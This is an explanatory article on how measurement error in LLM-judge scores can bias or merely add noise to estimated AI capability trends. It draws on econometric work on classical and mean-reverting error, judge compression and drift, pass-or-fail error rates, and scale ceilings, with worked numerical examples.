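# Measurement error in AI-judge scores and bias in estimated AI capability trends

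## What is a capability trend scored by an AI judge, and what counts as an error in it?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can write legal opinions, research reports and whole programs. A simple marking program cannot grade most of this work, and experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a second language model, the LLM judge. To estimate how fast AI is improving, researchers put the same questions to models from several years, average the judge's marks for each model and fit a line through the averages. The slope of that line is the capability trend. Some of the judge's mistakes only make the estimated slope less precise, but others make it too steep or too shallow, and marking more answers does not correct that.

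### How an LLM judge marks an answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and published its judging instructions. In the simplest version, the judge receives a question, one answer and a request to assess the answer impartially for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It writes a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format so that a program can extract the number. The instructions do not define the difference between a 6 and a 7. Other versions add a reference solution, or show the judge two answers and ask which is better.

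When judging which of two answers was better, GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A trend also requires that a score of 7 represent the same quality for an early model as for a later one, and agreement on preferences does not establish that.

Other judges return pass or fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with 2,500 expert-written items that have short or multiple-choice answers. Its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini model, checks whether the tested model's final answer matches the answer key, allowing for differences of form such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The tested model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts.

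The same evaluation can produce both a trend in average marks and a trend in pass rates, and the two trends can differ. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge (GPT-5.4-mini) receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, with no information about which system wrote it. It marks the answer on the several dimensions of a rubric, a written scheme of what earns marks, and these marks add up to a raw score out of 100. Following the convention of the German state examination, 50 is a pass.

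### From marks to a slope

Four models released a year apart might get average marks of 4.0, 5.5, 5.5 and 7.0 out of ten on the same questions. Linear regression finds the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from these points to the line as small as possible. Here the line starts at 4.15 and rises by 0.9 marks a year. This 0.9 is the slope, the difference in average mark associated with a release date one year later. The slope is fitted to all four averages at once, so it need not match the gains between neighbouring models, which here are 1.5, 0 and 1.5.

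Statisticians call the quantity on the vertical axis the outcome and the one on the horizontal axis the explanatory variable. The explanatory variable is usually the release date, though some analysts use another measure of progress, such as the computing power used in training. Analysts normally report the slope with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the points scatter about the line. The 95% interval for the numbers above is wide, from about 0 to 1.8 marks a year, because there are only four points.

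### Reference scores and judge error

The judge score, S, is the mark the judge gave an answer, and the reference score, Y, is the mark the answer should have had. The judge error is e = S − Y. If a judge gives 7.5 to an answer that deserved a 6, the error is +1.5.

The reference score is a standard of comparison that comes from experts, an answer key or an automatic test, such as one that runs a program and checks its output. Any of these sources can be wrong.

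Experts disagree with each other when grading the same answers. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts and several LLM judges checked the same answers to 101 tasks against a list of criteria. The experts agreed with each other at 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts at 0.603 and 0.605. Because these two judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, a disagreement between one of them and an expert doesn't by itself show who was wrong.

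Answer keys contain mistakes too. The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* audited samples of their own questions and estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set, and about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 items, confirming 668 as released, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or reference answer had been faulty. The selection process probably raised the error rate, because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models mostly failed to answer, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter.

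Such errors can affect a trend as well as a level. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses a point, while the score of a model that could not have solved it is unchanged. As models improve, they lose more points this way, so the reference scores themselves rise too slowly.

Analysts who correct for judge error need a reference to measure it against, and they usually use the human verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats human evaluation as ground truth and assumes that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. As a result, e includes mistakes in the reference as well as the judge's. If an expert marks an answer one point too low and the judge marks it correctly, the calculation still gives a judge error of +1.

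Judges also make errors of their own, and these are partly random. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on checking research reports and coding work against detailed rubrics, and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, but each additional verdict helped less. Repeating the judgment doesn't correct an error that recurs every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so that its readings are consistent but wrong. A second judge may not reveal the error either, because two judges can share the same bias.

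### Two different slopes

People who read a trend line often want to know about latent capability, the underlying ability that a score is meant to reflect. No examiner marks it directly, and it has no natural top mark. Its slope is how fast the ability itself grew, whereas the slope of the reference score is how fast marks would have risen if the experts or the key had graded everything.

The trend in marks can differ from the trend in ability even when every mark is right. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter sets out a standard model in which quality varies continuously and a series of thresholds divides it into marks. The thresholds need not be equally spaced, so the same gain in ability may raise the score by a whole mark at one level, half a mark at another, and hardly at all near the top of the scale. The pass mark in *BenGER* is a cruder example. A model whose answers all improve from 45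 to 55 goes from failing everything to passing everything, while an improvement from 60 to 90 does not change its pass rate.

Estimating the second slope requires a statistical model that links ability to scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to combine results from many benchmarks, and estimates that leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fitted model defines those units, so the figure is not comparable with a slope in marks per year.

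Judge error, defined as S − Y, matters for estimating the slope of the reference score. A judge with no error would reproduce that slope exactly, but its scores could still misrepresent latent capability.

### Classical and non-classical error

Economists dealt with imperfect measurements long before AI evaluators did, and their textbooks contain a reassuring rule about classical error. Error is classical if it averages zero and is unrelated to the true value and to every other variable in the regression. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) adds that it must also be unrelated to any errors in measuring those other variables.

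The effect of classical error depends on which axis it is on. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) explains that classical error in the outcome makes the estimated slope less precise but leaves it right on average. The error moves points up and down, but it is no more likely to raise the late ones than the early ones, so it only adds to the existing scatter.

The four models can serve again. Let 4.0, 5.5, 5.5 and 7.0 now be their reference scores, and let a judge make average errors of +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.3. These errors average zero and have no correlation with either the date or the reference score. The judge scores come out at 4.3, 5.2, 5.2 and 7.3, and the slope is still 0.9. The confidence interval widens, from about 0 to 1.8 to about −0.3 to 2.1. (Real errors would not cancel so neatly in any one sample. The rule promises only that they favour neither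 direction.)

Classical error in the explanatory variable does more harm. It spreads the points horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. Hausman calls this the "Iron law of econometrics", meaning that the estimate is usually smaller than it should be. The estimated slope is, on average, about the true slope multiplied by the share of the measured variance that is real. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, that share is 80%, and a slope of 0.9 becomes 0.72. Collecting more data of the same quality does not correct this. The risk is small for release dates, which are mostly a matter of record, but greater for training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate.

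A judge score is normally plotted on the vertical axis, where classical error does not bias the slope. But non-classical error, which is related to the reference score, the date or another variable in the regression, can bias a coefficient in any direction and even reverse its sign, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out for scores produced by language models.

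A judge's errors can average zero and still bias the trend. Suppose the errors on the four models are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. They sum to zero but rise with the date, so the fitted slope is 1.1 when it should be 0.9. The points lie exactly as close to the line as they would with perfect marks, so the confidence interval is no wider and does not reveal the bias. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same problem with two groups of people whose answers a language model simulates. If the simulated answers are slightly too high for one group and too low by the same amount for the other, the errors cancel overall but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong.

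Judge errors may not be classical, and with pass-or-fail verdicts they cannot be unless the judge makes no errors. The judge can err only by rejecting a correct answer or accepting an incorrect one, so the direction of the error depends on the reference score. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it for any model that is right more often.

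Graded marks can meet the textbook conditions more easily, but they may still fail to. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider reported values that are best guesses from limited information. Such guesses vary less than the true values, which reverses the familiar results, so that error in the explanatory variable causes no bias, while error in the outcome pulls the slope towards zero. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, finds this pattern in American growth statistics, where early estimates vary less than revised ones, and shows that it can also make standard errors misleadingly small. A judge that gives a middling mark when it cannot tell how good an answer is would produce the same kind of error. Bound and colleagues report that, in survey data that researchers could check against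 records, errors are quite often negatively correlated with the true values.

None of this evidence from economics is about LLM judges, and a judge could in principle err without changing the slope. Bias in a trend in judge scores depends on whether S − Y stays the same on average as answers get better, as one model replaces another and as the years pass.

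## When does judge error bias the slope rather than only add noise?

Judge error biases the slope of a capability trend when the error rises or falls with model release date. Otherwise, even large errors only shift the trend line up or down or add scatter around it.

### The slope identity

The least-squares slope is Cov(S, t) / Var(t), the covariance of score S and date t divided by the variance of the dates. The variance is the average squared difference between each date and the mean date. The covariance is the average product of each score's difference from the mean score and the corresponding date's difference from the mean date. It is positive when later models tend to score higher.

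The judge score is the reference score plus the judge error, so Cov(S, t) is the sum of Cov(Y, t) and Cov(e, t). Dividing by Var(t) gives

fitted slope = true slope + Cov(e, t) / Var(t)

where the true slope is the slope of the reference scores. The last term is also a slope: an analyst who plotted the judge's errors against release date and fitted a line would get exactly this number.

In the earlier example, the errors rose from −0.3 to +0.3, a slope of 0.2 marks a year, which raised the fitted slope from 0.9 to 1.1. If all four models had deserved the same mark, these errors would have produced an apparent gain of 0.2 marks a year, even though the judge was never more than 0.3 marks wrong. A judge that marks every answer two marks too low does not change the slope, because a constant error has no covariance with the date.

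Errors tied to particular questions also cancel if every model answers the same questions. For example, a judge that is too generous on every poetry question adds the same amount to every model's average. The errors do not cancel if later models face a different mix of questions, or if the generosity depends on which model wrote the poem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports a similar result by Perkowski (2025) for experiments that use language models in place of people. An error specific to one simulated person cancels in a comparison of that person's answers under two conditions, provided the language model does not favour one of the conditions.

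Highly accurate labels can still produce a large bias. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which labels that were right 90% of the time gave a regression estimate about 30% off and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) also warns of this problem with labels that are more than 90% accurate.

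*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that the slope is unbiased if the errors are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables, the true outcome and any unobserved confounders. In its example, a language model reads medical records for adverse drug reactions, and its error rate must be the same for patients with and without a reaction, for patients on the new drug and the old one, and for short and long hospital stays. This condition is stricter than a trend line needs, since the identity requires only that the errors be uncorrelated with the date. But errors that depend on the reference score usually depend on the date too, because newer models tend to deserve higher scores.

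### Compression and drift

A judge may compress the scale, so that its marks rise too little as answers improve. Its marks may also drift with the release date even when quality stays the same, for instance because it likes the style of newer models. A simple model contains both errors:

S = a + λY + γt + u

The constant a reflects the judge's general severity or generosity. λ (lambda) is how many marks the judge score rises when the reference score rises by one. γ (gamma) is how many marks the judge adds for each later year of release at equal quality, and u is noise unrelated to quality or date. A perfect judge would have λ = 1 and the other three terms equal to zero.

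Let the reference scores follow a line of their own, Y = c + βt + v, where β is the true slope and v is each model's distance from the line. Substituting this into the first equation gives

S = (a + λc) + (λβ + γ)t + (λv + u)

The terms in the last bracket are unrelated to the date, so the fitted slope is λβ + γ on average. The identity gives the same answer, since the error S − Y has slope (λ − 1)β + γ.

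For a judge with λ = 0.7, the results are as follows.

| Drift, γ (marks a year) | Fitted slope if the true slope is 1 | Fitted slope if the true slope is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Compression alone reduces the fitted slope by 30%. It cannot create a trend where there is none, because 0.7 times zero is zero, and it cannot turn a rise into a fall, because λ is positive. Drift can create a false trend or reverse a real one. When γ is 0.3 and the true slope is 1 mark a year, the two errors cancel and the fitted slope is correct. If progress then sped up to 2 marks a year, the fitted slope with the same judge would be 1.7.

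We cannot tell from judge scores alone which of these cases applies. A fitted slope of 1.0 could come from a true slope of 1.0 and a perfect judge, a true slope of about 1.43 and a judge with λ = 0.7 and no drift, or a true slope of about 0.71 and a judge with λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5.

Pure compression also makes the estimate look more precise. Suppose a judge with λ = 0.7 and a = 1.65 marks the four models whose reference scores are 4.0, 5.5, 5.5 and 7.0. Its marks are 4.45, 5.5, 5.5 and 6.55. The slope falls from 0.9 to 0.63, and the 95% interval narrows from about 0–1.8 to about 0–1.3. The slope and the interval shrink in the same proportion, so a test for any trend gives the same result as before, although the estimated speed is too low.

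### The same model in wage data

Economists developed this model while studying how people report their pay. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) compared people's answers to a large American survey with their Social Security records, and introduced the term "mean-reverting" for errors that pull reports towards the average. Bound and Krueger estimated λ at 0.65 for earnings growth.

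For *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (1989), Bound, Brown and colleagues interviewed several hundred workers at one large manufacturer and checked their answers against the company's files. Reported earnings were fairly accurate, but the errors were negatively related to true earnings. An analyst who used the reports as the outcome would understate the effect of other variables on earnings by 10 to 17%. In a 2001 review, Bound and colleagues added that standard corrections do not remove the bias when errors are non-classical, but they can often put bounds on it.

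Researchers had found that real wages rise in booms and fall in recessions. Kim and Solon (2005), in *Implications of Mean-Reverting Measurement Error for Longitudinal Studies of Wages and Employment*, argued that mean-reverting error had probably made the estimated slope of this relationship too small. Shin and Solon (2006), in *New Evidence on Real Wage Cyclicality within Employer-Employee Matches*, showed that the fitted coefficient is λ times the true coefficient β. They put λ at roughly 0.8 for growth in both earnings and hours, which implies that earlier studies may have understated the movement in wages by about 20%.

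Shin and Solon also describe a case in which compression makes a slope too steep. Hourly pay is earnings divided by hours, so its percentage growth is roughly the growth in earnings minus the growth in hours. Suppose that in a boom a worker's earnings rise by 8% and hours by 5%, so hourly pay rises by about 3%. If the worker reports earnings correctly but only four-fifths of the change in hours, reported hourly pay rises by about 4%. In practice, people compress changes in earnings about as much as changes in hours, which is evidence against the economist Paul Devereux's suggestion that something like this explained the rise of wages in booms.

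The same thing could happen with a judge score that has several parts, such as a rubric that awards marks for content and deducts marks for errors. Suppose newer models earn 1.5 more content marks a year but lose 0.5 more marks a year for errors, because they attempt more. The true slope is 1.0. A judge that marks content correctly but registers only 70% of the change in deductions would give a slope of 1.15. The rule that compression shrinks a trend applies when the whole score has a single λ.

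### Compression from a judge's uncertainty

A judge whose marks are best guesses, in the sense of Hyslop and Imbens, compresses the scale even if it has no systematic preference for middling marks. Its errors are unrelated to the marks it gives, so λ equals the share of the variance in reference scores that the judge can predict from its information.

The bias in the slope depends on which differences the judge misses. Nalewaik distinguishes two cases. If the information behind the outcome measure already includes the explanatory variable, these errors leave the slope correct but make its standard error too small. If the explanatory variable carries information about the outcome that the measure lacks, they shrink the slope towards zero.

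A λ measured on one set of answers may therefore not apply to an AI capability trend. A judge might recognise that a 2026 model writes better answers than a 2023 model but struggle to tell either model's best answers from its worst. It would heavily compress the differences among any one model's answers but compress the trend only a little. A judge that ranked weak answers well but missed what sets the newest models apart would have the opposite problem, which a check on older answers would not reveal.

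Nalewaik tested the prediction on American data by regressing economic growth on stock and bond prices. The coefficients rose when he replaced early estimates of growth in gross domestic product with later ones based on fuller data. They rose again when he used gross domestic income, which measures the same total from the income side and appears to capture more of the real variation. If errors in the outcome only added noise, as the textbook rule implies, the coefficients should have stayed about the same.

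Nalewaik is also sceptical of the equation with a constant and a multiplier, which the λ and γ model extends. He calls the equation highly stylised and finds that it does not fit the growth data. He argues that once errors can be systematic, there is generally no reason to prefer one such model to another. The objection also applies to judges, whose λ may differ between the middle of the scale and the top. The slope identity holds for errors of every form, so the objection does not affect it.

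### Pass-or-fail verdicts

When the judge only passes or fails answers, the outcome is the share that it accepts. Let p be a model's true success rate. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the incorrect ones, so the judged success rate is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + J × p

where J, the Youden index, is TPR minus FPR. If both rates are the same for every model, this is the earlier equation with a = FPR, λ = J and no drift. The judge then shrinks every difference between models to a fraction J of its true size.

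Hausman gives an equation of the same form for yes-or-no survey answers. He notes that the data are still informative as long as the two error probabilities add up to less than one, which is equivalent to J being positive. He also cites simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes significantly biased estimates from the standard statistical models for such data, even in large samples.

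The error rates may differ between models, however. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the consequence for an old and a new version of an AI agent. Subtracting the old model's judged success rate from the new model's and collecting terms gives

judged difference = J(old) × true difference + δ

δ = ΔTPR × p(new) + ΔFPR × (1 − p(new))

where ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the new model's rates minus the old model's. δ (delta) is the amount by which the new model's judged success rate differs from what it would have been under the old model's error rates.

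Suppose the old model succeeds on 40% of tasks and the new one on 50%. On the old model's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, so J is 0.5 and the judged success rate is 60%. For the new model, the TPR stays at 0.9, and the table shows what happens as its FPR varies.

| FPR on the new model | δ | New model's judged success rate | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 points | 55% | −5 points |
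| 0.4 | 0 | 65% | 5 points |
| 0.6 | +10 points | 75% | 15 points |

The true gain is 10 points in every row. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the judged gain is half the true gain. The judged gain is 50% too large in the row where the judge accepts the new model's wrong answers more often than the old model's, and it becomes a decline in the row where the judge accepts them less often. In general, the judged difference has the wrong sign when δ has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than J(old) times that difference.

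Small improvements are therefore the easiest to misjudge. If the new model succeeded on 50% of tasks and the old one on 48%, the first term would contribute only 1 point, and a 3-point fall in the FPR would be enough to make the better model look worse. Li found that judges of coding agents accepted failed work from more capable agents more often, which pushes the judged gain upwards.

Error rates can differ between models even if the judge treats both models alike on every task. For example, a new model may solve problems whose solutions are harder to recognise, which lowers the judge's overall TPR for that model. Li shows that such a judge can distort a comparison. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the new model solves 20 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved, a true gain of 10 points. If J is 0.3 on the 20 tasks and 0.8 on the 10, the judge's scores will on average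 rise by 6 points from the 20 tasks and fall by 8 from the 10, a net decline of 2.

Li does not present the decomposition as new and traces it to work on misclassification by Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977).

### Judge scores as the explanatory variable

Analysts sometimes put the judge score on the horizontal axis, for example to estimate how much the use of an AI product grows with each extra mark of quality. Suppose use rises by β for each mark of the reference score, and the judge score is a + λY + u. The fitted slope is then, in large samples,

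β × λVar(Y) / (λ²Var(Y) + Var(u))

Compression and noise now bias the slope in opposite directions. Noise flattens the line, as in the textbook case. Compression steepens the line by squeezing the points together horizontally, so that one judged mark stands for more than one real mark. With λ = 0.7, Var(Y) = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the fraction is 0.7 / 0.59 and the estimated slope is about 1.19β. Without compression, the same noise would give a slope of about 0.91β.

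If the noise variance were 0.21, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the judge would be Hyslop and Imbens's best-guess judge. That judge would still shrink a capability trend by 30% if it missed quality differences between dates as much as it missed other quality differences.

The 1989 study by Bound and colleagues shows a partial offset of this kind. If the errors in reported earnings had been classical, a regression using reported earnings as an explanatory variable would have understated the effect of earnings by 15 to 30%. Because the errors were mean-reverting, the likely understatement was only 8 to 24%.

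Errors in an explanatory variable can also depend on the outcome. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines regressions of people's pay on labels assigned by a language model. In its LinkedIn data, the members of the group of interest that the model missed tended to be better paid, and these omissions account for the whole bias. Precision, the usual check, does not detect this problem because it measures the share of assigned labels that are correct, which leaves out the people the model missed.

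### When one judge supplies both variables

An analyst might use one LLM judge to score both reasoning and writing, to test whether models that reason better also write better. If a confident tone raises the judge's scores, the judge will overrate both qualities in models that sound confident. The errors in the two scores are then correlated, so the scores can be correlated even if the qualities are not.

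Bound and colleagues' 1989 study gives a general formula for errors on both axes:

bias = (slope of the outcome's error on the measured explanatory variable) − β × (slope of the explanatory variable's error on the measured explanatory variable)

For a trend on release date, the explanatory variable has no error, the second term vanishes, and what remains is the slope identity.

Suppose true reasoning scores have a variance of 1, and the judge's errors on each axis have a variance of 0.25 and are unrelated to true quality. If the errors on the two axes are also unrelated to each other, a true slope of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4. If their correlation is 0.8, the fitted slope is 0.56. With the same correlation and a true slope of zero, the fitted slope is 0.16, so the judge's errors alone produce an apparent relationship between two unrelated qualities.

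Hyslop and Imbens similarly found that measurement error could make the estimated effect of education on earnings too high or too low. The range of estimates consistent with plausible amounts of error was widest when the errors in the two variables could be correlated. If the error is classical, running the regression in both directions gives limits on the true slope. Hausman notes that no such limits exist if the measurement error is correlated with the error term of the regression, and errors from a shared judge create that correlation.

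### Why marking more answers does not help

More data shrink the standard error of the slope but not the bias, Cov(e, t)/Var(t), so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. *Who Is the Regression About?* cites a proof by Battaglia and colleagues (2024) that the bias from AI-generated labels persists as the sample grows.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is normally distributed and unbiased, the interval contains the true slope 95% of the time. A bias of one standard error lowers this to about 83%, a bias of two to about 48%, and a bias of three to about 15%.

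Suppose the true slope is 1.0 mark a year and the judge adds a bias of 0.1. If 100 questions give a standard error of 0.1, and that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, then 400 questions give 0.05 and 900 give about 0.033. The bias stays at 0.1, so it grows from one standard error to two and three, and the coverage of 95% intervals falls from 83% to 48% to 15%. A typical interval with 900 questions would run from about 1.03 to 1.17, entirely above the true slope. A bias of about 2.2 standard errors would produce the 40% coverage in Egami and colleagues' simulation.

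In most real trends, some of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of models around the trend line, which extra questions do not reduce. With only four models, the interval may be wide enough to include the true slope despite the bias. The bias is most dangerous in large evaluations with many models and thousands of questions, because readers are most likely to trust their narrow intervals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that even corrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence if the analyst applies the same error rates to both.

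## What does a scale with a top and a bottom mark do to a trend?

A scale with a top and a bottom mark can distort a capability trend even if the judge has no preference for any model or style. The judge can err in only one direction at either end of the scale, so its errors there don't cancel out. Marks also stop rising once answers reach the top, even if the models are still improving. This affects human examiners as much as LLM judges.

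### Errors at the ends of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 10, any mistake a judge makes on an answer that deserves a 10 must be too low a score, and any mistake on one that deserves a 1 must be too high. A judge that makes both kinds of mistake compresses the scale, and its errors tend to be negatively correlated with the reference scores. The errors can be classical only if the judge makes no mistakes on answers that deserve a 1 or a 10, or if there are no such answers.

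Scoring errors that average out in the middle of a scale become a bias at the top. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge might, for example, mark a fifth of answers one point too high and another fifth one point too low, whatever their quality. Its errors average zero on answers that deserve a 6. Answers that deserve a 10 can't be marked too high, so their average error is −0.2. If 10% of a 2023 model's answers and 60% of a 2026 model's answers deserve a 10, and none deserve a 1, the average error moves from −0.02 to −0.12. The estimated slope between the two models is then too low by about 0.03 points a year, which is a small bias.

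Real errors at the ends of the scale can be much larger. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports 1-to-5 ratings by LLM judges of answers to a benchmark with a key. Without seeing the key, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. If a correct answer deserves a 5 and an incorrect one a 1, the average errors were −1.09 and +1.32, and the two averages differed by 1.59 marks instead of 4. λ was therefore about 0.4. If a model's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, its average score should rise by 0.4 marks but would rise by only about 0.16.

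When the judges could see the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, and λ rose to about 0.8. So the limits of the scale explain why the errors moved scores toward the middle, but much of the errors' size came from the judges' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the remaining gap may not be error, since a wrong answer with mostly sound reasoning might deserve more than a 1.

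### The exact result for pass-or-fail scores

With a pass-or-fail score, every answer is at one end of the scale, and the covariance between error and reference score follows from the judge's error rates. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, let S be 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not, and let p be the share of answers that are correct.

The product S × Y equals 1 only when the answer is correct and the judge accepts it, so its average is TPR × p. The average of S is FPR + J × p, as before, and the average of Y is p. A covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

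Cov(S, Y) = TPR × p − (FPR + J × p) × p = J × p(1 − p)

The variance of Y is p(1 − p). Since e = S − Y, subtracting Var(Y) from both sides gives

Cov(e, Y) = −(1 − J) × Var(Y)

This covariance is negative for every judge that makes mistakes, as long as the model gets some answers right and some wrong. If half the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, J is 0.6, Var(Y) is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.1.

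As success rates approach 100%, few wrong answers remain for the judge to accept, and its false rejections matter more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system passes 65% of tasks, a true gain of 2.0 percentage points. If the judge's TPR is three points lower for the new version, the judged success rate falls by 65% of three points, or 1.95 points. This turns what would have been a measured gain of 1.70 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. At a true success rate of 95%, the same change in the judge would lower the judged rate by 2.85 points.

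### How a ceiling bends a steady trend

A ceiling can distort a trend even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose answer quality has no upper limit but the marks stop at 10. The quality of each model's answers is normally distributed around the model's average, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge records the quality of each answer exactly, except that anything above 10 gets a 10.

For a model with average quality q, the average mark is

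q − φ(10 − q) + (10 − q) × [1 − Φ(10 − q)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. The results for models one unit apart are as follows.

| Average quality | Average mark | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.99 | |
| 9 | 8.92 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 9.60 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 9.92 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 9.99 | 0.07 |

A small improvement in quality raises the average mark only by raising the marks of answers still below 10. These make up 84% of the answers when average quality is 9, 50% when it is 10 and 16% when it is 11.

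If a developer released the first four models a year apart, the fitted slope would be 0.65 marks a year, even though quality rose by one unit every year. The last gain would be about a third of the first, so an analyst could easily conclude that progress had slowed. A panel of perfect experts would produce the same slope, which correctly describes the trend in the reference score but not the trend in latent capability.

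The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect. Models that start below the lowest useful mark appear to make little progress until their answers begin to earn marks, and then seem to speed up.

### Steady progress in success rates

Trends in success rates bend in a similar way. Many statistical models of tests assume that ability raises the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. A model family that starts at a log-odds of 1 and gains one unit a year has success rates of 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in successive years. The yearly gains shrink from 15 percentage points to 7 and then 3.

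Over the same period the failure rate falls from 27% to 12%, 5% and 2%, more than halving every year. Someone who counts the additional tasks a model can complete would see a slowdown, while someone who has to repair the failures would see rapid and fairly steady improvement. Earlier in its development, the same model family would have seemed to accelerate, because raising the log-odds of success from −4 to 0 at one unit a year gives success rates of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%.

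An imperfect judge lowers the ceiling to the TPR, because that is the judged success rate of a model that never fails. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, true rates of 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% become judged rates of 72%, 85%, 91% and 93%. Converting the judged rates to log-odds gives yearly gains of 0.77, 0.59 and 0.35 units instead of the true, steady gain of 1 unit a year. A statistical model that corrects for the scale's ceiling therefore has to allow for the judge's errors too.

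### When a judge avoids the lowest mark

A judge can also raise the floor of a scale by rarely giving the lowest scores. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, scored the same responses with two LLM judges. Judge B rarely gave a 0, so it gave neutral scores to responses that Judge A scored as keeping a proper boundary. The average score in the control conversations was 0.289 under Judge A and 1.207 under Judge B.

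The two judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. But the benchmark measures effects by subtracting each chatbot's control score from its score in the test conversations, and those differences changed substantially with the judge. One of the 24 differences was negative under Judge A, compared with eight under Judge B. The change was largest for the chatbots with the lowest control scores, Anthropic's Claude models, whose measured effects became negative on all three dimensions tested. *CoMPASS* therefore treats the order of the chatbots as its main finding and the sizes of the effects as specific to Judge A. An unclear clause in the rubric probably caused the disagreement between the judges.

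A judge like this would hide progress among the weakest models. The capability trend line would look flat in the early years and then rise, much as it does when the scale itself has a floor.

### Comparing two trends

To learn whether a new training method speeds up improvement, analysts sometimes take the gain of a model family that adopted the method and subtract the gain of a family that did not. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both families would have gained the same number of marks without the method.

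A ceiling breaks that assumption. Suppose the new method has no effect and both families improve by one unit of quality, the adopters from 8 to 9 and the others from 10 to 11. In the table above, the adopters gain 0.93 marks and the others 0.32, so the method appears to add 0.61 marks. If the adopters had been the stronger family, the method would have appeared harmful. Human marks on the same scale would produce the same false effect.

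This problem is familiar in economics. In *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, Lee and Lee (2025) say that applying difference in differences to outcomes with a restricted range is problematic, and they recommend statistical models designed for such outcomes.

### Checking whether a ceiling is responsible

Even when scores are near the top of the scale, a ceiling may not be the cause of a particular result. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested for ceilings in people's ratings of their own attitudes, using data from experiments with personalised AI-generated scenarios about policy risks. Someone who picks 5 on a 1–5 scale may hold exactly that view or a stronger one. The paper therefore compared ordinary regression with a Tobit model, which assumes that the true position behind a rating at either end of the scale is at that limit or beyond it.

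In the second study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top mark by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones because the ceiling had hidden part of the effect. In the first study, fewer than 1% of people chose the top mark on a question about the budget of the US National Institutes of Health, and using Tobit barely changed the estimate, from 0.12 to 0.13.

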